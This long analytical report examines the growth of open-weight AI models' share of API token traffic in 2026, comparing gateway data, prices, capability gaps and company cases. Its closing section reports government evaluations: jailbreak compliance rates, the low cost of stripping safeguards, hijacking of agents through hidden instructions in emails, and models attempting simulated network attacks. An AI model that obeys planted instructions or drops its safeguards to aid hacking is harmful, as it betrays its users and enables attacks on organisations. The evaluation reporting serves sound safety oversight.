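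It is unclear how much of Fireworks's traffic the 40 trillion covers. Lambert treated it as one part of the total, which he expected to be well above 100 trillion a day. On his reading, customised models would be less than 40% of the total. Constellation Research gave 40 trillion as Fireworks's whole volume, with more than 95% of it on customised models. The two accounts can't both describe the same period, since their totals for Fireworks, one of the largest hosts, differ by a factor of more than two.

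Lambert also plotted public token volumes from Baseten and Together AI alongside those from Fireworks. Growth was nearly exponential even before the increase he expected to follow GLM 5.2. He treats the three companies as a guide to the whole market because their success depends directly on demand for open models.

Host figures measure the amount of open-weight use but not its share of total AI use, because these companies mainly sell open-weight models. A host's volume could double while its customers also doubled their use of Claude. Hosts also decide when to announce figures, and a fast-growing startup has an incentive to do so when the figures look good. Lambert described the available evidence as "noisy platform metrics, marketing-related metrics from startups, and imperfect public evaluations".

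His caution applies more to the exact levels than to the direction. Even if OpenRouter's figures were off by ten points in both late 2025 and June 2026, the open-weight share would still have risen a great deal. But with errors that large, there is no point arguing over whether OpenRouter or Vercel had the higher share in September.

### Datadog's traces

Datadog sells software that monitors other companies' applications and keeps a step-by-step log, or trace, of each request to a model. In March 2026, the most common model in its customers' traces was GPT-4o, an old closed model that OpenAI had already removed from ChatGPT. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* drew on data from more than a thousand customers, and 63% of those using language models used OpenAI's.

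This is compatible with Vercel's figures, although it looks like evidence against a shift to open-weight models. The traces come from March, before DeepSeek V4 was released, and even in April open-weight models accounted for only 11% to 13% of tokens on Vercel's gateway. Datadog's adoption figures also count organisations rather than tokens, so heavy users get no extra weight.

The bigger problem is that Datadog had no open-weight category. It tracked selected models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and grouped all other labs under "Other". Datadog's customers could have used DeepSeek very widely without it appearing by name.

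The traces are better evidence of how slowly companies drop old models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% of organisations in its first month, but 19% were still using Sonnet 4.5 and 22% were still using GPT-4o. Datadog concluded that teams test new releases quickly but are slow to retire the models they already run. Similarly, many small teams on Vercel's gateway still relied on Gemini 2.5 Flash in the autumn. Because of this lag, any shift will show up later in a count of organisations than in a count of tokens.

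### Surveys and spending records

Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) put open-source models at 19% of enterprise usage, up from 11% a year earlier, and 4% of spending. Menlo invests in Anthropic and so benefits if businesses believe that closed models are winning, but the growth it reported in open models' usage doesn't support that belief.

If usage here means tokens, Menlo's figures imply that closed models cost about 5.6 times as much per token as open ones. The Stochastic Parrot found a matching gap in list prices, so the 19% and 4% figures are at least consistent with each other.

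The 4% may be too low, however. In its previous report, Menlo Ventures (2025) excluded the revenue of model-hosting companies such as Fireworks from its market total. Much of companies' spending on open-weight models goes to such hosts, so if Menlo did the same in 2026, it missed a large part of that spending.

Menlo also found that Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on model access rose from 40% to 55% in a year, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Google also lost spending share on Vercel's gateway in the summer. But the share of Datadog's customers using Gemini rose by 20 percentage points in the year to March. A lab can gain customers while losing spending share if the new customers spend little.

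In another survey, closed models were well ahead at the start of the year. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed technology chiefs at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies for a16z. Their report, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, described an "emerging oligopoly" of leading labs. They published it in January, so it doesn't cover the rise that began in spring.

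The Decoder reported that more than a third of companies in an a16z survey preferred closed models, and that this preference was growing. But the preference is weak evidence of how many tokens companies use with each model. A company that prefers Claude for its most important work might still have DeepSeek sort millions of documents, which could easily use more tokens than all its work with Claude.

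Ramp's data on American businesses' spending give a more recent upper limit on open-weight models' share of usage. Fortune (2026) reported that frontier models, the most capable ones available, fell from about 53% of these businesses' usage in early August to 45% by September. The other 55% included open-weight models and cheap closed ones, such as OpenAI's smaller GPT versions. If Ramp counted only closed models as frontier, open-weight models had at most 55% of usage, and probably much less. Open-weight models had already passed 55% on Vercel's gateway in August. A few weeks before reporting Ramp's September figure, Fortune had described the company's data as pointing to "at least a minor shift" towards Chinese models, with Anthropic and OpenAI still dominant.

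### How the records compare

The table lists the available open-weight shares of tokens side by side for similar dates. Menlo's column gives shares of usage, and its latest figure appears under September because its spending data run to that month. OpenRouter's April and July figures count only Chinese open-weight models.

| Period | Vercel | OpenRouter | Databricks | Menlo Ventures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
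| Late 2025 | under 10% | about a quarter to a third | – | 11% |
| April 2026 | 11% to 13% | over half of the top nine's tokens | – | – |
| May to early June | at least 17% | 69.1% of named models' tokens | – | – |
| July | 36% | over half | 7.3% | – |
| September | over 70% | 64% or 83% of the top ten's tokens | about 33% | 19% |
| November | – | at least 71% of the top nine's tokens | 30.9% | – |

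In July, the open-weight share on Vercel's gateway was about five times as high as on Databricks. Databricks counts more kinds of models as open-weight than Vercel does, and it leaves out traffic to outside providers, which probably raises its figure too. Counting both gateways by the same rules would therefore widen the gap, so the most likely explanation is that their customers differ.

OpenRouter's customers seem to care most about price. Free versions of MiniMax M3 and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra were among its ten most used models in September, and together they processed 11% of the top ten's tokens. A developer paying for their own experiment has a strong reason to pick a free model. An engineer at a bank gains less from a lower bill and presumably needs approval before sending company data to a new supplier.

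Vercel's customers, mostly teams building applications, fall somewhere in between. Many are small and watch their costs, but their users will complain if the product gets worse. Their open-weight share went from well below OpenRouter's to a similar level within about four months.

The rise also reached each group at a different time. Open-weight models probably had most of OpenRouter's tokens by early June and most of Vercel's in August, but they have not had more than about a third on Databricks. The same shift could be spreading from price-sensitive developers to application teams and then to large companies. If so, the open-weight share on Databricks would eventually approach Vercel's.

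The plateau on Databricks since September is a reason for doubt. Large companies may have already moved the work that suited open-weight models and kept the rest on closed ones, or OpenAI's price cuts may have temporarily halted the rise. Two months of flat figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The open-weight share on OpenRouter may also have levelled off, since the November minimum is only two points above June's figure, but the true November share could be much higher.

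The records differ less on open-weight models' share of spending than on their share of tokens. Open-weight models accounted for 4% of spending in Menlo's report and perhaps 5% to 7% on Databricks. Vercel put their share of spending on its gateway at under 4% in June, and Vaughan-Nichols reported 14% for August. Closed models received most of the spending in all of these records, even where they processed less than half of the tokens.

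Token counts also depend heavily on agents. Menlo reported that agents generate 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, about seven times as many as people do. Datadog estimated that 69% of its customers' input tokens in March were system prompts, the standing instructions an application sends with each request. None of the companies publishes a share that leaves out repeated text, so it is hard to know how much repetition adds to the differences between their figures.

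### What no record covers

According to Yicai Global, OpenRouter's data leave out usage through labs' own APIs, cloud platforms, companies' own servers, consumer apps and web products. Vercel's and Databricks' data have much the same gaps.

Use inside China is probably the largest gap in these records for open-weight models. Chinese companies and consumers can get DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi directly from the labs or through Chinese cloud services. None of the records measures that traffic, so the worldwide open-weight share could differ a lot from any figure in the table.

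Adding the records together wouldn't fill the gaps either, because some records overlap. If a developer sends a request through OpenRouter and a host such as Fireworks runs the model, both companies count the same tokens. Monitoring the same application with Datadog would create a third record.

Datadog may be in the best position to improve on this. Its software monitors the application itself, so in principle it can log calls to Anthropic's API, calls through a gateway and calls to a model on the customer's own servers in the same way. If Datadog divided its "Other" category by model and published shares of tokens as well as of organisations, it could show how much open-weight use the gateway data leaves out, at least among its customers.

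## Price, capability and companies' reasons for switching

Open-weight models' share of Vercel's traffic began to climb in April 2026, probably because they became good enough for more kinds of work while agents were making the bills for closed models much larger. Low prices alone can't explain the timing, since open-weight models were already much cheaper than closed ones before then. By late September, closed labs had cut prices so far that OpenAI's cheapest new model cost about as much as DeepSeek's.

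### List prices and the cost of one agent task

On 10 September, DeepSeek replaced V4 Flash, the model behind much of the rise, with V4.1 Flash, and it now redirects requests for the old model to the new one (DeepSeek, 2026). Prices are halved outside peak hours, which fall within the Chinese working day, so customers in the United States can pay the lower rate during normal office hours.

The table compares V4.1 Flash with other current models, using list prices per million tokens. The last two columns show the cost of an example task in which an agent makes 40 requests. The first request contains 20,000 tokens and each later one adds 2,000, so the last contains 98,000. The inputs total 2.36 million tokens, of which 98,000 are new and the rest are repeated. The model writes 500 tokens per request, or 20,000 in total.

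| Model | Weights | Input | Cached input | Output | Task with caching | Task without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | open | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.03 | $0.37 |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.04 | $0.25 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | open | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 | $0.09 | $0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | closed | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.62 | $4.92 |
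| GLM-5.3 | open, after a delay | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $0.81 | $3.39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $1.24 | $9.84 |
| Kimi K3 | open | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $1.27 | $7.38 |

DeepSeek's dollar prices come from Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, and its cached rate of 0.02 yuan comes from TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). OpenAI and Moonshot AI publish the prices for Luna and K3. The Claude prices come from CloudZero, which sells software for tracking AI costs. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives Z.ai's price for GLM-5.3, and Doubleword, a model hosting company, lists a price for the Flash version.

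With caching, the cost for Opus 5.5 is $1.24, the sum of 0.098 × $4 for new input, 2.262 × $0.20 for repeated input and 0.02 × $20 for output.

Kimi K3's input and output prices are a quarter lower than Opus 5.5's, but the task costs slightly more on K3 because Anthropic charges less for cached text. Likewise, Sonnet 5.5 is cheaper than GLM-5.3 for this task despite higher input and output prices. For long agent tasks, the price of cached text can matter more than labs' advertised prices.

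These comparisons assume that every model needs the same number of tokens and that all repeated text qualifies for the cached rate. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* states that the Kimi service keeps cached text for five minutes by default, so a tool that takes longer to respond could make the next request much more expensive. Some labs also charge extra to store text in the cache, which would add about ten cents to the Opus task. According to CloudZero, Claude models since version 4.7 split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than earlier ones. If K3 splits text the way the older Claude models did, the same work would cost about $1.60 on Opus 5.5.

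The price gap was larger during the summer. Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, cost $5 for input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. The example task would have cost $2.12 with Opus 5, so K3 was 40% cheaper. Most of the rise on Vercel's gateway happened before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 at lower prices on 22 September.

### Whether the price gap changed

The Stochastic Parrot calculated that the median list price of closed models was 5.6 times that of open-weight ones, at $1.975 versus $0.352 per million tokens. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 3.75 to 9.05, which supports a real difference in price.

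The analysis also concluded that the price gap had "simply never moved" in three and a half years, but it found only that there was no clear trend, which doesn't show that the gap stayed the same. In The Stochastic Parrot's regression, closed models cost 7.8 times as much as open ones in May 2023, and the central estimate of the trend reduces that to about 4.2 times by November 2026. The uncertainty is so large that the gap could have more than doubled or disappeared. A simpler comparison in the same analysis found a larger gap among newer models, at 5.9 times for the newer half and 4.8 for the older half.

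It also used a single download of OpenRouter's price list from 6 November. Each model appears at its November price next to the date OpenRouter first listed it, so the data can't show what customers paid in 2023 or even in July. A model whose price fell by 80% appears to have always had the lower price, and models that OpenRouter has dropped are missing.

The analysis weights every model equally and doesn't adjust for quality. When Tunguz compared only leading models in July, the median open-weight one was 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while V4 Flash was about 90% cheaper. Even when prices per token stay flat, customers can get much more for their money as models improve. Mozilla found that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months.

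Z.ai's prices are better evidence that price alone didn't set the timing. In May, *Pricing*, the company's price list, listed GLM-4.7-Flash as free and GLM-4.7-FlashX at $0.07 per million input tokens, half the price of V4 Flash. Neither produced a shift like the one that followed V4 Flash. Z.ai's main models became more expensive, going from $0.60 for input and $2.20 for output with GLM-4.7 to $1.40 and $4.40 with GLM-5.1 and, later, GLM-5.3.

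The open-weight share on Vercel's gateway rose by 20 points in August, even though prices at the cheap end of the market became less favorable to open-weight models. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July. DeepSeek raised its prices on 16 August, which Mozilla describes as the first rise in an open-weight model's list price. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists V4 Flash at $0.22 for input and $0.66 for output outside peak hours, and twice that during peak hours, up from $0.14 and $0.28. The open-weight share set its daily record six days after DeepSeek's increase.

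V4 Flash was still far cheaper than Claude, so this doesn't show that customers ignored price. Some customers may have started moving their work before the prices changed.

A constant price gap can also matter more as companies use more tokens. Suppose a company spends $2,000 a month on a closed model and could save 80% by switching. The saving is $1,600 a month, which may not justify weeks of engineering work. If its agents then use twenty times as many tokens, the saving is $32,000 a month and the engineering costs about the same. The growth of agents could therefore have triggered switching in 2026 even if relative prices had stayed the same.

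Companies' bills for closed models could also rise without any change in list prices. Opus cost the same per token from February to July, but Opus 4.7 introduced the change in how Claude splits text into tokens in April. A company that upgraded from Opus 4.6 would have paid roughly 30% more to process the same documents. *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026) reported that Chinese labs were using rising prices for top American models to attract customers, and this increase may be part of that rise.

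### How far open-weight models lag behind

Most estimates put the best open-weight model around four months behind the best closed one in September 2026. The three measures that Mozilla collected cover different things:

| Measure | What it measures | Gap on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | results from many benchmarks on one scale | 5 points; the average of 8 points is about 4 months |
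| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | composite test score | 3 points |
| Mozilla's estimate from METR data | length of task a model can complete | about 4.4 months |

The research organisation Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points, or about four months, between open-weight and closed models. At that rate, the five-point gap in September was equivalent to two and a half months. The gap tends to shrink when an open-weight lab releases a strong model and widen again when a closed lab does.

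METR, which evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Mozilla estimated that closed models' horizons were 1.74 times as long as those of open-weight models. Closed models' horizons doubled every 5.5 months, so the gap equals about 4.4 months of progress at that rate. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a horizon of around 12 hours.

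Mozilla concluded that either kind of model "does the job" on tasks shorter than eight hours and that neither does on tasks longer than twelve. These cutoffs are too sharp, because a model with a 12-hour horizon still fails half of 12-hour tasks and succeeds at some longer ones. Mozilla also calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, so the estimate is less reliable than METR's own measurements would be.

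The gap between open-weight and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index narrowed quickly in mid-2026. In the week of 25 May, Tunguz found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 45.3, about 80% of the leading closed model's 56.3. He wrote that the best open-weight model had been at 48% a year earlier, but according to his notes that was the average from November 2025 to January 2026, so the rise was faster than he suggested. In July, Kimi K3 scored 57, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. That put it third overall and slightly above the best closed model of late May. If Artificial Analysis scored both models the same way, K3 was less than two months behind the best closed models on this index.

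GLM-5.3 later reached a composite score of 60, but composite scores can hide large differences between tasks. K3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work through a command line, scoring 88.3 to Sol's 88.8. In Mozilla's comparison, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 rating points on professional knowledge work, which corresponds to graders preferring Fable's work about 63% of the time. When tested on finding several facts in a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. Labs ran many of these tests on their own models, so small differences mean little.

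Tunguz's plot of ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous answers, shows a different pattern for ordinary chat. Open-weight models stayed close to closed ones for nearly a year after DeepSeek released R1, but closed models pulled ahead again in early 2026. Open-weight use still grew, so customers may have cared more about whether a model could do their work than about how far it trailed the leader.

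### Whether open-weight models became good enough in mid-2026

One hypothesis is that customers switched because open-weight models became good enough for long agent tasks in mid-2026. A small improvement could have had a large effect, since errors add up over many steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it finishes a 40-step task only 13% of the time. At 98% per step it finishes 45% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 67%. Real agents can often notice and fix their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

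Whether a model is good enough also depends on its price and the cost of failure. The example task costs about $1.21 less on V4.1 Flash than on Opus 5.5. If a failed attempt wastes $10 of somebody's time, V4.1 Flash is the better choice as long as its failure rate is no more than about 12 percentage points higher than Opus 5.5's. If a failure costs $100, the limit is about one percentage point.

Some of the release dates fit the hypothesis well. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, and with Mozilla's 4.4-month lag, an open-weight model would match its time horizon around mid-June. Z.ai released GLM 5.2 to developers on 16 June. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* described it as a rival to the leading closed models on tasks that agents carry out by themselves, and *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reported that it was the first Chinese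 model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark. Kimi K3 followed a month later. Customers were willing to pay far more for these two models than for DeepSeek's, which also fits the hypothesis.

The hypothesis doesn't fit the token shares nearly as well. The rise on Vercel's gateway began in May with V4 Flash, which DeepSeek sold as a cheap model, and GLM 5.2 contributed little to June's total. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models had more than half of the top nine models' tokens by mid-April, before any of these releases. If companies switched only because models passed a single capability threshold, the shift should have happened on both gateways at about the same time.

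More plausibly, each kind of work has its own threshold for switching, and customers reach it at different times. V4 Flash was probably good enough in May for many low-risk coding jobs with many steps. GLM 5.2 and K3 were then good enough for some harder work. On OpenRouter, where price matters more to customers, weaker models may have been acceptable earlier.

August's jump may also have followed an improvement in quality. DeepSeek's price list labels the V4 Flash version "0731", which suggests an update on 31 July. Mozilla reported that on 3 August DeepSeek became the most used lab on OpenRouter by number of requests, passing Google, which had led for 51 weeks. The timing suggests that the update helped, but DeepSeek was already growing quickly, so the update may only have continued that trend.

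September is harder to interpret because price and quality changed together. DeepSeek said that V4.1 Flash performed better than the larger V4 Pro, and priced it lower than V4 Flash had been in August. Either change could have helped raise the open-weight share above 70%.

Demand for models that are merely good enough predates 2026. Tunguz found that about 82% of tokens for the popular models on OpenRouter went to models outside the top tier in the three months from November 2025, and about 85% in the three months to late May. He counted a model as top-tier if it scored within 10% of the best one. The larger change was in which of the less capable models customers chose, as DeepSeek took over work from cheap closed models such as Google's Gemini Flash.

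### Harvey and other companies

Harvey, which sells AI agents to lawyers, is the clearest case of a company whose costs pushed it towards an open-weight model. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of the year to minus 50% by June. Customers began using its agents much more after a March update, and Harvey's token use has risen twentyfold this year.

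Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. At a 50% margin, Harvey spent 50 cents on those costs for every dollar of revenue, and at minus 50% it spent $1.50. In August, it released its own model, made by training Kimi K3 further, and its margin became positive again.

Judging by list prices, this is plausible, but only just. K3 cost 60% as much as Opus 5. If all of Harvey's costs had been for Opus and it had moved everything to K3, its costs would have fallen from $1.50 to 90 cents per dollar of revenue, leaving a margin of 10%. In practice, Harvey kept using Opus for its hardest tasks, according to a slide that Anthropic showed investors. Bloomberg's sources also credited other changes in how Harvey used AI, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from K3. Harvey declined to comment on the figures.

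Constantin mentioned several similar companies. Abridge, which makes software for clinicians, is building a model on Nvidia's open weights. Decagon sends 80% of customer queries to its own models. Ramp is considering training a model for the first time, and its co-chief executive, Karim Atiyeh, said that this "made absolutely no sense a year ago". Each of these companies handles many similar tasks, so it can more easily recover the cost of training a specialised model.

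DevRev, which makes customer support software, gave quality as its reason. Its chief executive, Dheeraj Pandey, told Gillin that the company got "almost the same accuracy and precision" from open-weight models on business tasks (*Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, 2026). DevRev designed the benchmark behind that claim, so the result may reflect its own kind of work more than business tasks in general. Gillin concluded that companies were matching models to tasks rather than abandoning the leading closed models.

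Box, which stores and manages companies' documents, found that the closed model Opus 5.5 used a third as many tokens as Opus 5, according to CloudZero. Opus 5.5 is also 20% cheaper per token, so Box's cost would fall by about 73% if the mix of input, cached text and output stayed the same. Switching from Opus 5 to K3 would have saved less at list prices if both models used the same number of tokens. However, Anthropic published Box's result to promote Opus 5.5, and it is unclear from the account whether Box had also tried an open-weight model.

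In Mozilla's survey with the research firm SlashData, developers who had tried open models and given them up were more likely to mention operational problems than those who kept using them, while cost and compliance made little difference. Among all respondents, 24% named maintenance as a challenge, 23% named deployment, and 17% said performance wasn't good enough. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla supports open-source AI, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate these problems.

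The individual cases can't show how common switching is or how often it works. Companies that save money by switching have a reason to tell investors and journalists, while those whose migrations fail will probably keep quiet. Most of the companies also changed several things at once, and Vercel's four-lab rule probably leaves out Harvey's own model. The cases show that some companies had strong reasons to switch, but they are weak evidence about why the gateway's traffic shifted.

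### Licences, customisation and control

The rise of open-weight models on Vercel's gateway owes little to the often-cited benefits of downloadable weights, such as customisation, data control and independence from a supplier, though these matter for companies like Harvey and Abridge. Vercel's figures for June and July count only tokens that the four labs processed on their own servers. Those customers were sending their text to the lab that made the model, just as they would with Claude, so they gained no extra control over their data.

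Some early users couldn't have downloaded the weights. Moonshot AI launched K3 with the weights "coming soon" and without disclosing the licence. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3's weights about two weeks after the model. In November, Z.ai opened GLM-5.4 to subscribers while the release of its weights was still only planned, according to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). Something else must have attracted early users of these models, although they may have liked knowing that they could host the model elsewhere later.

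Licences had an indirect effect by letting hosts compete on price. Merge lists nine companies that sell V4.1 Flash, with peak-hour input prices from $0.135 to $0.30 per million tokens. Fireworks charges $0.22 at any time of day, compared with DeepSeek's $0.30 at peak. No company can undercut Anthropic on Claude without Anthropic's permission. However, permissive licences were common well before April, so they don't explain the timing either.

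Customisation may become a stronger reason to switch. By 21 November, OpenAI had closed its fine-tuning service to new users and planned to let existing users continue training only for the coming months. New customers who want to train a model on their own examples now have more reason to choose an open-weight model. The change came too late to affect the summer's figures.

Companies also worry that a closed lab could cut them off. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French lab Mistral, argued in July that closed models give their providers "immense leverage", and pointed to Anthropic cutting off the coding tool Windsurf while building a rival product. In September, OpenAI moved to end its contract with another coding tool, Cursor, after SpaceX bought the company. Mensch has an interest in making this argument because Mistral sells open-weight models, but businesses that compete with their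 supplier do face this risk.

Buying an open-weight model from its lab carries much of the same risk. DeepSeek raised its prices in August and withdrew V4 Flash in September. Moonshot AI plans to retire its hosted K2 models by the end of December. Open weights let customers look for another host or run the old model themselves, but they have to make the switch. A team that kept requesting V4 Flash from DeepSeek would have received answers from a different model.

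### Closed labs' cheap models

Closed labs responded to the competition by cutting prices very sharply. The example agent task would have cost 44 cents on GPT-5.6 Luna before 30 July, at the old prices listed in *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI's cut brought it to 9 cents. It fell to 4 cents with GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released on 22 September, according to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026). Anthropic later released Haiku 5.5 with the same input and output prices as GPT-6 Luna for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

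OpenAI attributed the July cuts to more efficient systems. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) added that cheap Chinese models had increased pressure on American labs to justify their prices. Both explanations are probably true, since efficiency lets a lab cut prices and competition gives it a reason to. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* recommended the cheaper models for jobs such as analysing large numbers of documents and classifying customer messages. Customers were already using cheap open-weight models for similar high-volume work.

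The cuts are a test of how much price matters. If customers chose DeepSeek mainly because it was cheap, the open-weight share should have stopped rising or fallen after late September. It leveled off at around 31% on Databricks, but on OpenRouter a single version of V4.1 Flash still had 31% of all tokens in late November, two months after GPT-6 Luna arrived at a similar price.

DeepSeek's remaining price advantage is in cached text, which outside peak hours costs less than a third as much as Luna's. That could still make DeepSeek cheaper for an agent that rereads a very long history. Developers may also find that V4.1 Flash does their work better, or they may not have tested Luna yet. Vercel could help separate these explanations by comparing how teams divided their tokens between the two models before and after 22 September, with separate figures for agents and for applications that make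 single requests.

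## Consequences for safety oversight and regulation

When a customer moves work from Claude to an open-weight model, Anthropic can no longer monitor that work or cut it off. Who runs the new model determines whether anyone else can. If DeepSeek runs its own model for the customer, for example, it has much the same powers that Anthropic had, but it has almost none if the customer or a third company runs a copy.

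According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, closed labs can detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access and withdraw a model. A lab that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up these powers. Each copy starts out with the lab's training to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often reverse it easily. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China (2026) put the cost of removing a recent Z.ai model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

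A host can restore some of this control for its own customers. It can filter requests and answers, limit or ban accounts, and stop offering a model. A gateway can also drop a model or a customer, and its logs show which model and host handled each request. But Vercel doesn't store the text that passes through its gateway, so it can't search an account's old prompts for signs of misuse.

None of this applies to a copy on private hardware. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that the organisation running such a copy has to handle access controls, logging and monitoring itself. Criminals have no reason to do this, though a bank may do it well.

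### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government has shown how completely it can shut off a closed model. On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department required a licence to export the models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

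In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the order was justified.

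According to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026), Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fable 5's volume on the gateway then recovered, but Vercel found that nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new users.

The figures don't show whether the early customers left. If 100 teams tried Fable 5 in the few days before the suspension, all of them came back, and another 900 joined during July, nine in ten users would still be new. To settle this, Vercel would have to publish the percentage of June's teams that returned. The volume figure does show that almost three weeks offline did little lasting damage to demand.

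The government could not have done the same to GLM 5.2, which Z.ai released four days after the directive. It could have ordered American hosts and gateways to stop offering the model, and download sites to remove the file. That might have stopped most business use in the United States, but every existing copy would still have worked. Similarly, when DeepSeek withdrew V4 Flash from its own service in September, anyone with the weights could keep running it.

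### Government tests of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, began testing these labs' models before the models gained much traffic on Vercel's gateway. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests in a jailbreak test, compared with 8% for American comparison models. NIST also reported security and censorship problems in the DeepSeek models that CAISI evaluated in 2025. These results don't carry over to V4, a different model.

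The 2026 evaluations focused on capability, especially hacking. If open-weight models are only slightly less capable than closed ones, defenders have little time to prepare before similar abilities become available without a closed lab's safeguards. The table combines results from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026), CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and AISI's tests of both models.

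| Model | Evaluator | Skills tested | How far behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | five fields, including hacking | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM 5.2 | CAISI | overall capability | about 6 months |
| GLM 5.2 | CAISI | hacking | about 4 months |
| GLM 5.2 | AISI | short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM 5.2 | AISI | attack on a simulated network | just under 7 months |

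CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks, in an evaluation that did not cover safeguards. On CAISI's combined scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 would solve more than 90% of tasks at a difficulty where V4 Pro solves half. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is more reliable because it chose its benchmarks before seeing any scores and included some that weren't public.

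For its July report on GLM 5.2, CAISI tested the model's safeguards and compared them with those of other models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. GLM 5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks. However, it never refused in ten longer tasks that had no openly malicious purpose but involved building working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

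For businesses that use agents, hijacking may be a more immediate problem. An attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM 5.2. When CAISI developed attacks for each model, GLM 5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM 5.2 but well behind the leading closed models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of 41 flaws in browser software, and GLM 5.2 scored 24%. K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

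The two institutes also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM 5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so the results are stronger evidence of a threat to small, poorly protected organisations than to well-defended ones. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found K3 more reliable than GLM 5.2 in long sessions.

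Z.ai treated its next model as a greater risk. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. According to the House committees, an American AI developer found in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model from April. If that model was GLM-5.3, released in August, it trailed Mythos Preview by about four months, at the short end of AISI's range. The developer may compete with Z.ai, but NIST also judged the model more capable at hacking than any previous open-weight model.

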